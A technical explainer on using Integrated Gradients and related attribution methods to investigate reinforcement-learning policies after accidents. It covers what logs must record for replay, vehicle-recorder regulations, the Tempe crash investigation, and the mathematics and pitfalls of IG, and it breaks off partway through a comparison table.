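# Integrated Gradients and Other Attribution Methods for Explaining Reinforcement-Learning Policies After Accidents

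## Policies, observations and the questions asked after an accident

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated road or a robot's workspace, and receives a numerical reward based on the results. Over many trials, the training procedure adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, which is a function that turns an observation into an action. Today this function is usually a neural network. These policies play games, steer vehicles and move robot arms, and sometimes they fail badly. Nobody wrote down the rule by which the network picks its actions, so an investigator cannot find out why a vehicle kept going by reading the source code.

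Attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients, offer a partial substitute. An attribution is a set of numbers giving each input's share in one output of the network at one moment. Where the inputs are pixels, researchers usually draw the numbers over the image as a heatmap, or saliency map. Investigators can also run counterfactual tests, in which they change a recorded observation, run the policy again and see whether the action changes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) points out that researchers first used several of the field's tools on classifiers, which are networks that label inputs, and later applied them to policies. This transfer is not straightforward, because a policy, unlike a classifier, runs in a loop.

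### The loop of observing and acting

One cycle of observing and acting is a timestep. It begins with an observation, which is everything the policy receives at that moment after software has cropped, rescaled or otherwise preprocessed the raw signals from a camera, a set of sensors or a game engine. When the policy chooses from a fixed set of actions, the network usually turns the observation into one score per action. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If a driving policy gives a score of 2 to keeping speed, 1 to braking and 0 to swerving, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program draws one action at random with those probabilities, the vehicle carries it out, and the sensors deliver a new observation. A complete run of timesteps is an episode.

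The random draw matters to an investigator because an attribution can explain why the policy gave swerving a probability of 0.09, but not why swerving was drawn. In the example, the vehicle swerves in roughly one of every eleven such situations, and nothing in the observation distinguishes that one from the other ten. Some policies avoid the issue by always taking the most probable action, and policies for continuous controls, such as a steering angle, may output the angle itself.

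The observation also rarely captures the whole situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes the state of the world, which the policy never receives directly, from the noisy and partial observation it does receive. For example, an image of a door could come from many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. Designers therefore often give a policy memory, either by feeding it several recent observations at once or by letting the network carry an internal state from one timestep to the next. With an internal state, the present observation alone no longer determines the action probabilities, so an explanation that covers only that observation is incomplete.

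### A policy and a value function in one network

Many training methods, called actor-critic methods, learn two functions together. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function that estimates the reward still to come from the present situation. Later rewards usually count for less because each further timestep multiplies them by a discount factor slightly below 1. Murphy gives the example of timesteps of a tenth of a second and a discount factor of 0.95, which correspond to looking about two seconds ahead. With these settings, a penalty for a crash ten seconds away is multiplied by 0.95 to the power of 100, which reduces it to about 0.6 percent of its size. So if the value estimate stays high until just before a collision, discounting may be the reason, and the high estimate doesn't show that nothing in the network represented the hazard.

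During training the critic serves as a yardstick for the actor. The algorithm that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced lets the policy act for a few timesteps and then computes what they call the advantage:

advantage = (discounted rewards over those timesteps + discounted value estimate where they ended) − value estimate where they began

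Training makes the action more probable if the result is positive, which means the outcome was better than the critic's estimate, and less probable if the result is negative. After training, the critic is not used to choose the vehicle's actions.

One network often computes both the policy and the value function. Mnih and colleagues typically used a single image-processing network with a softmax output for the policy and a separate output for the value, and shared every layer before those outputs. An investigator can therefore compute attributions for at least two outputs, and those for the value output explain the forecast of reward rather than the action. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin and McInroe, 2025) reports that when the actor and critic had separate representations, the actor's tended to specialise in information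 relevant to the action, and the critic's in information about value and about how the environment changes. A shared layer presumably has to hold both kinds, in which case finding an internal feature that responds to oncoming traffic does not show that the feature affected the steering, because it may affect only the value output.

Some policies have no actor. In Q-learning, another family of methods, the network estimates the future reward for each available action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate.

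### Gradients

Training and many attribution methods both use gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change. Each slope is the rate at which an output changes when that quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose a distance sensor reads 20.0 metres and the probability of braking is 0.40. If a reading of 20.1 metres would lower the probability to 0.39, the slope for that sensor is about −0.1 per metre.

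Training uses slopes with respect to the network's weights, the millions of internal numbers that the algorithm adjusts to make well-rewarded actions more probable. Attribution keeps the weights fixed and uses slopes with respect to the inputs instead. A large slope then means that the output is sensitive to that input at that point.

A slope only describes the effect of small changes. If an obstacle has raised the probability of braking to 0.999, moving it slightly closer or farther away barely changes that probability, so the slope is near zero even though the obstacle is the reason for braking. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by summing slopes along a path from a neutral reference input to the actual one.

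### What counts as an accident

An accident here is an episode that ended in harm, a collision or clear failure at the task. Examples include a car hitting a barrier, a robot arm dropping its load and a game character dying before reaching its goal. A mediocre score alone does not make an episode an accident.

The definition depends only on how the episode ended. An episode can meet it even if the policy chose well, since another driver may have made a crash unavoidable, or the brakes may have failed after the policy called for them. An episode can also meet it even if the policy collected a high reward, because designers sometimes reward the wrong thing.

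Games and simulators define when each episode starts and ends. A vehicle in daily use has no such boundaries, so investigators must choose where the episode begins, and they may choose a point after the decision that led to the accident.

That risk comes from the loop between the policy's actions and its later observations. Suppose a policy steering a car along a mountain road keeps its speed into a wet bend at timestep 40. By timestep 55 the car has slid towards the outer edge and a guardrail fills the camera image. The policy steers hard left, and at timestep 60 the car hits an oncoming van. A saliency map for timestep 55 might well highlight the guardrail, and it could be correct, but the guardrail was in the image because of what the policy did fifteen timesteps earlier. If an image classifier were given the same frame, its earlier labels would have played no part in producing that frame,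 so the pixels can be enough to explain its label.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. If the network errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert encountered, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T timesteps of acting for itself, because one mistake may lead to observations unlike any in the expert's demonstrations, where further mistakes become likely. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the network could average up to 10 mistakes over 100 timesteps, while a classifier would average 0.1 mistakes on 100 unrelated images. The bound does not carry over to a reinforcement-learning policy, which usually trains on situations that its own actions brought about, but the policy's mistakes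 can compound in the same way when it strays into situations that training seldom covered.

### Three questions

After the crash on the mountain road, someone will ask why the car did it. That can mean any of the following:

1. Which signals drove the action at this timestep?
2. Did that action lead to the accident?
3. Would a different observation have changed the action?

A formula helps to keep them apart. If one leaves the rewards aside and assumes that the observation reveals the whole situation s, Murphy's expression for the probability of a run of timesteps is a product:

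p(run) = p(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Each π is the policy's probability for the action it took, and each p after the first is the environment's response.

To find which signals drove the action, attribution divides the output of a single policy π among its inputs. This requires the network, one observation and the policy's internal state, if it has one. It doesn't use anything that happened on the road afterwards.

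Whether the action led to the accident depends on all the later factors in the product, and is decided mostly by physics and other people's driving. The investigator can test this with continued replay, which means restoring the environment at timestep 40, substituting braking for keeping speed, and letting the policy act from there, preferably many times if chance plays a part. This requires a simulator or a very good reconstruction. The investigator also needs a candidate action to replace. If it is unclear which of several hundred to choose, methods for locating the decisive timestep have to come first.

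To find out whether a different observation would have changed the action, the investigator edits the recorded frame, for instance by making the wet road look dry, feeds it to the same policy π and reads off the new action probabilities. This is single-decision replay with a counterfactual observation. It needs no simulator, but it doesn't show whether the car would then have stayed on the road, which again requires continued replay.

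People easily confuse these questions, both in conversation and in research. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an agent's behaviour from its outcomes and from predictions of those outcomes, and they argue that similar earlier work often left unclear which of these it was explaining. In their example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where a road sign gives the direction and distance to its destination. The car follows the sign and turns right, but turning left would have led to the same place by a route of equal length. The sign therefore influenced the turn but not the distance travelled. If the car had crashed somewhere that both routes share, even a perfectly accurate account of how the sign influenced the turn would not help explain the crash. The printed distance could help someone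 predict the length of the trip even if the car never used it, so an explanation of a value estimate can single out a signal that had no effect on the action.

The same junction example also shows that an input's share in an action can differ from the effect of removing it. Beechey and colleagues imagine two versions of the car. The first obeys the direction on the sign and tosses a coin if the direction is missing. The second turns right if it receives either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles", and tosses a coin only if both are missing. With the full sign in view, both cars always turn right. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the rise in the probability of turning right, from 0.5 to 1, by averaging what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could arrive. Direction gets the whole 0.5 for the first car, while direction and distance get 0.25 each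 for the second. If only the direction is covered, the first car goes back to tossing a coin, but the second still always turns right. An investigator therefore can't conclude from the 0.25 that the second car would have behaved differently without the direction, or from the unchanged turn that the direction played no role.

Research has covered the three questions unevenly. Saulières reviewed papers published no later than 2024. Of these, 54 explain a single action by the importance of its inputs, and only five of those 54 construct a counterfactual state. Only 13 explain a sequence of actions, where a link between a decision and an accident would have to appear. Paper counts are a weak measure of quality, and most of the saliency-map experiments used Atari games, where restoring an earlier moment and trying a different action is far easier than on a mountain road.

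## What must be recorded to replay a decision

To explain why the car on the mountain road kept its speed at timestep 40, investigators must run the policy on that timestep again and get the same result. The log therefore has to hold everything the result depended on. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on software for robot manipulation, offers a convenient way to list it. A policy that draws its action at random is equivalent to an ordinary function with a random number as one more input:

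proposed action = f(weights, observation, memory, random number)

### The policy and its inputs

Without the weights, investigators have no function to run and no gradients to compute. The current version of the software cannot replace them if the developer has updated the policy since the crash. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a service that handles continuous policy changes by storing every policy under a unique ID and writing that ID into the record of each decision. Retraining with the original code may not recover lost weights, because results in deep reinforcement learning can vary substantially with the random seed, as *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) notes. Training a new network on the logged actions does not help much either, because the copy could match every logged action and still respond differently to the unlogged observations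 on which Integrated Gradients and counterfactual tests run the network.

To replay a decision, investigators need the observation as it entered the network, after preprocessing. A recorder may save compressed video for people to watch, while the policy received a cropped and shrunken frame. Raw signals are enough only if the exact preprocessing code also survives, along with any values it used at the time of the decision. Suppose the code subtracts the average of past readings from each distance reading and divides the result by their standard deviation. With an average of 15 metres and a standard deviation of 5, a reading of 20 metres enters the network as 1.0. If the average and standard deviation have changed to 18 and 4 by the time investigators copy them, the same reading becomes 0.5, and the attribution describes the network's response to an input it did not receive when it made the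 decision.

A replay must also restore any memory the policy uses. If the policy receives the last four frames at once, investigators need the three frames before timestep 40 as well. If the network carries an internal state, they can recompute it by feeding in every observation since the last reset, but only if the recording goes back that far. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data before overwriting it, while car recorders may keep as little as 30 seconds. If the policy had been running for an hour, a 30-second recording begins with an unknown internal state, and a replay that starts from a blank one may produce different probabilities. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes this problem in a collision-avoidance program supplied as compiled software with a hidden internal state. Returning to an earlier moment required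 repeating the whole sequence of random seeds from the start.

The random number matters mainly for continued replay, where a different draw can send the car down a different path. A log can record either the random generator's seed (its starting number) or the drawn numbers themselves, which are safer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, warns that a seed does not guarantee an exact repeat. One reason, according to *Retriever*, is that graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, so rounding changes the last digits. These differences are usually harmless, but they can change the action when two actions have almost equal scores.

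### Outputs, timing and overrides

Investigators can recompute the action probabilities from the weights, the observation and the memory, but they need the original probabilities to check the replay. If the log shows 0.24 for braking and the replay gives the same value, the files are probably the right ones. A replay value of 0.61 would mean something is wrong, which nobody would notice without the logged figure. The log must also include the sampled action, because the probabilities do not determine it.

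If the camera and radar write separate files, the record must show which image the software paired with which radar reading at each timestep. It must also show when each reading was captured, not only when it arrived. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so an image that arrives that late shows a stationary obstacle 2 metres too far away. Without capture times, investigators cannot tell whether the policy responded badly to a current image or sensibly to an old one.

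A safety layer is separate software, such as automatic emergency braking, that can block or replace the policy's action. The log must show both the action the policy proposed and the action the vehicle carried out. If it shows only the vehicle's action, investigators might compute an attribution for a braking decision the policy never made, or blame the policy for failing to brake when another program cancelled its command.

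*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists six similar preconditions for replaying the decisions of AI agents that use software tools. One is a description of the environment detailed enough to recreate the moment of decision. Investigators also need this description to restore a simulator and try other actions. The paper's automatic check confirms only that the records exist. Comparing replayed probabilities with logged ones is a stricter test, but it cannot detect a log that someone has altered consistently. *Auditability Is Not One Property* uses hash-chained logs to guard against tampering. Each entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry, so changing one entry breaks its match with the next.

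### Information that ordinary training discards

Some gaps in a record are permanent because the computation that produced the record discarded the missing information. Shrinking an image merges many pixels into one. Softmax turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10, so the scores cannot be recovered from logged probabilities. A value estimate discards far more because it reduces every future it takes into account to a single number.

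In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved that an agent's intended outcome cannot in general be recovered from its value estimates after ordinary training. By intended outcome they mean the future states that contribute to the agent's estimate of an action's value. Their theorem covers environments with more than one optimal policy, and a small example is enough to prove it. An agent moves up or down twice. After a first move up, a second move up earns 2 and a move down earns 1. After a first move down, these rewards are swapped. Without discounting, up-up and down-down both earn 2, so the starting position's value of 2 does not show which of these routes the agent would take.

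An investigator who runs the policy forward can see what it does now, but not which outcomes its training built into its estimates. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. It stopped drawing cards too early, and the data they had collected during training showed that its estimates gave too much weight to going bust. Simulated hands would show how often the agent actually went bust, which can differ from the weight its estimates gave to that outcome.

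Their remedy is to collect the missing information while training is under way. Beside each action value Q, the training program keeps a table H, which they call a belief map, of the discounted number of times the agent can expect to visit each state and take each action there. After every step it updates the table by the rule

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the state and action just visited and zeros elsewhere, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action with the highest Q there, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the update. The rule is the usual Q update with visits in place of rewards, so multiplying each entry of H by the matching reward and adding up the results gives Q. In the example, the map for moving up first contains one visit to the second step of up-up, and the map for moving down first contains one visit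 to the second step of down-down. Both add up to 2, but the maps distinguish the two routes.

The proof that H and Q always agree requires both tables to start at zero. Neural networks start from random weights, so the guarantee fails for deep Q-learning, and Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to misassign accountability. The method also suits small problems best. For a pole-balancing task, Yau and colleagues divided all possible situations into 162 cells, but the images from a car's camera can't be reduced to such a short list. With tables, a complete log of the training steps would serve the same purpose, because anyone could apply the update rule to it later, but few developers of large systems are likely to keep one.

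### Accident recorders and legal duties

Robotics researchers have asked for better records for about a decade. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box", a robot's equivalent of a flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argued that if the device also stored the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. That may be true for a program that applies written rules, but a neural network's internal states are long lists of numbers that the investigator would still have to interpret.

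*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris et al., 2022) turns the idea into a draft open standard for recording sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb et al., 2024) describes a trial of it in a staged accident, with volunteers as the wearer, the witnesses and the investigators. The investigators combined interviews with the recorder's data to establish what had happened and why. A driverless vehicle may have no driver to interview, and SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) gives this as a reason for a minimum set of data.

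Existing rules for vehicles require much less data than replay needs. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a record of events such as activation, emergency operation, a collision or an aborted lane change. Each entry includes the reason where appropriate, the position, the software version and a time accurate to within one second. Investigators could use the software version to find the right weights if the manufacturer has archived them. But the list contains no observations or action probabilities. The timing is also too coarse to identify a single decision, since at ten timesteps per second, an error of one second either way covers about twenty decisions.

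The newer UN rules require more. In June 2026 a UN forum approved global rules for automated driving that require a data storage system (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows the working groups, the system stores time-stamped events, plus continuous data on vehicle motion and sensors around a collision. A correction to the draft, also listed there, makes camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. If timesteps on the mountain road lasted half a second, the decision at timestep 40 came ten seconds before the collision at timestep 60, which is three seconds before the first required image.

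These rules do not yet bind manufacturers everywhere. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to the draft regulation on approving such vehicles. The draft counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A parallel global technical regulation lets each country decide how to implement it and does not automatically change US law, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

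Car suppliers have objected to the volume of data. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns of inflated storage costs and overcomplicated vehicles. The objection has some force for raw signals, because eight uncompressed high-definition colour cameras at ten frames per second produce about 1.8 terabytes an hour. It is weaker for the inputs to a small policy, because greyscale observations of 84 by 84 pixels at the same rate need only about 250 megabytes an hour.

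The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before they inform the authorities. This last duty may be the most useful to an investigator because it protects the weights. Most of these duties do not apply yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main ones, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not postpone the reporting duty, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the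 rules that define those systems were postponed.

Cars and industrial robots largely fall outside these articles. The Act leaves vehicles to their own legislation, and the amendments do the same for machinery. By 2 August 2028, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, including those on keeping logs and reporting incidents.

Under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Claimants can use this rule to seek archived weights and logs, but they cannot obtain observations that nobody stored.

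### The investigation of the Tempe crash

In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which published its report in 2019, used the car's logs to reconstruct what the driving software had computed in the last seconds before impact. The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her alternately as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, which made its prediction of her path less accurate. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay its response by one second to limit false alarms.

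The held-back response shows why a log must include more than the executed action. A record of the brakes alone would have shown no response until the last moment, and investigators could have concluded that the car's sensors had missed her. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking system made by Volvo, the car's manufacturer. In most of Volvo's simulations of that system, the car avoided the collision.

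The NTSB report describes no attribution method, and the investigators had little need for one. Uber's software passed results between separate components for detection, prediction and planning, and the logs held readable labels such as "bicycle". An attribution would be more useful for a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, because it produces no such labels.

Newer investigations have relied on similar evidence. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings on two incidents involving driverless Waymo cars, and mentions camera footage and messages but no attribution method. Both investigations were still open in March 2026. In Austin, Texas, a car stopped for a school bus and its software sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered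 "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The assistant's answer was also an input to the decision, and even an accurate saliency map over the camera image would have left it out.

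## How Integrated Gradients divides one output among the inputs

Once investigators can reproduce a decision from the log, they can calculate which signals drove it. Suppose a car brakes on an empty road and a van hits it from behind. The log shows a radar echo, r, and a camera detection, c. Both were false, and both had the value 1. Suppose also that the policy's score for braking is

F(r, c) = min(1, r + c)

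The score rises with either signal until it reaches 1 and then stays there. A real policy has far more inputs, but a neural network can compute this function exactly, because min(1, r + c) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − r − c). ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

### Saturation

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when r + c is 1, and in the recorded observation r + c is 2. Raising or lowering either the radar or the camera signal by 0.1 therefore leaves the score at 1. Both slopes are 0, so the plain gradient attributes nothing to either signal, even though these two signals alone made the car brake.

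This problem is called saturation, and it arose earlier when an obstacle had raised the probability of braking to 0.999. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), illustrates it with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat from x = 1 onwards. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a two-input version that behaves like the braking score. Saturation is probably most common in decisions where the evidence for an action is overwhelming, and investigators often care about those decisions.

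In a large network the slopes are rarely all zero, and small leftover slopes can mislead more than zeros would. Sundararajan and colleagues found that plain gradients tend to highlight irrelevant features. If a heatmap scales its colours to the largest value, even tiny slopes can look like strong evidence.

### The formula

IG also uses the slopes at points where the output still responds. It starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the signals, and moves in a straight line to the actual observation. The share of input i is

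IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here F is the output to explain, x is the recorded observation, x′ is the baseline, and x_i and x′_i are their values for input i. α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the observation, so x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the line between them. The derivative ∂F/∂x_i is the slope of the output with respect to input i at that point. Because α runs from 0 to 1, the integral is the average slope along the line. IG multiplies this average by the input's change from its baseline value, x_i − x′_i.

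In the braking example, the baseline is (0, 0), where neither sensor detects anything. The points on the line are (α, α), so r + c equals 2α, which reaches 1 halfway along. The output's slope with respect to each signal is 1 up to that point and 0 beyond it. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and each signal changes by 1, so each receives 0.5. The two shares add up to F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = 1.

An investigator with this result would examine both sensors, whereas the plain gradient pointed to neither. The calculation does not show that the signals were false. As with the road sign at the junction, a share of 0.5 does not measure the effect of removing the radar echo. The shares are also relative to the baseline (0, 0).

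A share can be negative, which means the input lowered the output. The same formula can also divide an output among the features of a hidden layer.

### Why the shares add up

The braking shares add up to the change in the score because IG satisfies completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

To prove this, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line. Then g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) is the output at the observation. As α increases, each input changes at the rate x_i − x′_i. By the chain rule, the output changes at a rate that adds up the effects of all the inputs:

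g′(α) = Σ_i ∂F/∂x_i × (x_i − x′_i)

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG shares. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), because the integral of a rate of change is the total change (the fundamental theorem of calculus). In the example, g rises at a rate of 2 over the first half of the line and is constant over the second half, so the total change is 1.

ReLU networks have kinks, where the slope jumps and has no single value. If the line crosses them only at isolated points, they don't affect the integral. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) contains a rigorous proof of completeness under conditions that suit common deep networks.

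The proof works for any smooth path with the same two ends, so completeness determines the total but not each input's share. Suppose the path raises the radar signal from 0 to 1 and then raises the camera signal. The score reaches 1 before the camera signal changes, so the radar gets 1 and the camera gets 0. The opposite order reverses the shares. IG uses a straight line, which raises both signals together.

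Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, used this freedom to train teams of agents in the game StarCraft II. They divided an estimate of the team's future reward among its members, using a path that followed the recorded observations and actions to the end of the episode. They argued that a straight line to an all-zero input does not reflect how the situation changed. If an investigator used the recording as the path in the braking case, and the radar echo had appeared slightly before the camera detection, the radar would get all the credit. That seems a poor answer if the policy has no memory, because it received both signals together when it braked.

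### The calculation and its cost

A computer cannot evaluate the slopes at infinitely many points, so it takes a sample:

1. Choose the output, the baseline and the number of points, m.
2. For each k from 1 to m, construct the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run the network forward on that input, then backward from the chosen output to get the slopes.
4. Average the slopes for each input and multiply by x_i − x′_i.
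5. Add up the shares and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′).

With m points, the calculation takes m forward and m backward passes, plus one forward pass for the baseline. Each backward pass gives the slopes for all inputs at once, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 percent of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. With 100 points per decision, an episode of 60 timesteps takes about 6,000 forward and 6,000 backward passes.

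Some applications need far more gradient evaluations. *XU-RS* (2026), a paper on language models, compared prompts with 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. That comes to 73,216 gradient evaluations, not counting any checks.

The last step of the list catches many errors. With ten points at the midpoints of equal intervals, α = 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, five points in the braking example have a slope of 1 and five have a slope of 0. Each signal gets 0.5, which is correct. The published formula samples at α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 instead. The first four points have a slope of 1, but the fifth is at the kink, where any slope from 0 to 1 is defensible. The software libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use 0 for ReLU at this point (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021, *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*). Each signal then gets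 0.4, and the error shows up as a total of 0.8 instead of 1.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that for smooth functions this gap equals the error in the numerical integral of the total. The usual remedy is to add points. In the braking example, an even number of points m leaves a gap of 2/m, so reducing it to 5 percent takes 40 points. Using midpoints can also leave a gap, because with eleven of them the middle one lands on the kink and each share drops to about 0.45.

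The error also depends on where the points lie. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error and chooses the points that minimise it. Each interval's contribution to the bound grows with the square of its width and with how fast the slope is changing there. Feng and colleagues remove the sampling error by building networks out of polynomials, for which a few well-placed points give the exact integral. Eight points are enough for a network with four polynomial blocks, but this helps an investigator only if the developer chose that design before the accident.

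A correct total does not prove that the individual shares are correct. For example, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the correct shares of the output min(0.5, a) − min(0.5, b) are 0.5 and −0.5. Sampling at 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 gives 0.4 and −0.4, which add up to the correct total of 0, so the check passes although both shares are wrong. Investigators should also double the number of sample points and check whether the shares change.

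*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tests a related method in this way on 1,012 images of the digit 3. The error in the total was below 1 percent of the change in output even with the fewest points tested. To check whether the individual contributions had stabilized, the paper compares them with a calculation that used 512 points. For the vast majority of images, the list of largest contributions at 64 points overlapped with the 512-point list by more than 90 percent.

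### The axioms

When a heatmap looks wrong, the fault may lie in the attribution method or in the network, and Sundararajan and colleagues could find no experiment that reliably told the two apart. They therefore set out requirements, which they call axioms, that any reasonable method should meet:

- Sensitivity: if the observation differs from the baseline in only one input and the outputs differ, that input must get a share other than zero.
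- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input must give the same attributions.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to the output at the observation minus the output at the baseline.
- Symmetry: if swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the observation and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal shares.

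The plain gradient violates sensitivity. For example, it is zero on the flat part of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), even if the output there differs from the output at the baseline. IG satisfies sensitivity because it satisfies completeness. If only one input differs from its baseline value, the others get zero attribution, so that input must account for the whole change in output. Two further axioms require that an input the function ignores gets zero attribution, and that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of each network's attributions.

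In the braking example, any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry gives 0.5 each to the radar and camera signals. Symmetry requires equal shares because the signals are interchangeable and have equal values, and completeness requires the shares to add up to 1.

Kinks can break these guarantees in practice. Suppose the braking score were the larger of r and c. A network could compute it as c + ReLU(r − c) or as r + ReLU(c − r). The two signals are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so every point lies on the kink. Because the libraries use a slope of 0 there, the first version attributes the whole score to the camera and the second attributes it to the radar. The attributions sum to the correct total in both versions, so the completeness check does not detect the problem. Exact ties are rare in raw sensor readings but common when detectors output only 0 or 1.

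Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that the axioms single out IG. They argued that only methods that sum gradients along a path can satisfy implementation invariance, completeness and the two further axioms, and that only the straight line preserves symmetry. Both claims were too strong. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) traced the first to an economics theorem about dividing the cost of a project, which assumes that higher demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. But a neural network's output can fall when an input rises, and a path that doubles back on itself is a counterexample. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no input may receive a negative share if moving inputs from the baseline towards the observation never lowers the output.

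*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* refutes the second step by giving another symmetric method, but describes its example as artificial, with no apparent reason to prefer it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) later identified sets of axioms that only IG satisfies. An expert witness can therefore defend IG as a principled choice, but shouldn't tell a court that no other division is mathematically possible.

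The axioms also don't make the shares stable. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that in networks with kinks, a tiny change in the observation can cause a disproportionate change in the attributions. For example, for the function ReLU(r − c) with a baseline of (0, 0), both shares are 0 at r = 1 and c = 1.001. At r = 1.001 and c = 1, they are 1.001 and −1, although the output has risen by only 0.001. Two consecutive camera frames could therefore produce very different saliency maps even if the policy behaved almost identically on both.

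Saturation can also add noise to the attributions. In the braking example, the flat half of the line contributes nothing. But Zhuo and Ge (2024) explain in *IG²* that in a large network, the slopes in such a region can be unrelated to the change IG is measuring, and they accumulate in the attributions. To address this, they use a curved path that quickly leaves the flat region.

### Other methods on the same case

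For the braking decision, with (0, 0) as the reference where a method needs one, the main alternatives give these shares:

| Method | Radar | Camera | Sum | Network passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| SmoothGrad (noise of 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1 forward and 1 backward per noisy copy |
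| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | n + 1 forward for n inputs |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | up to 2ⁿ forward for n inputs |
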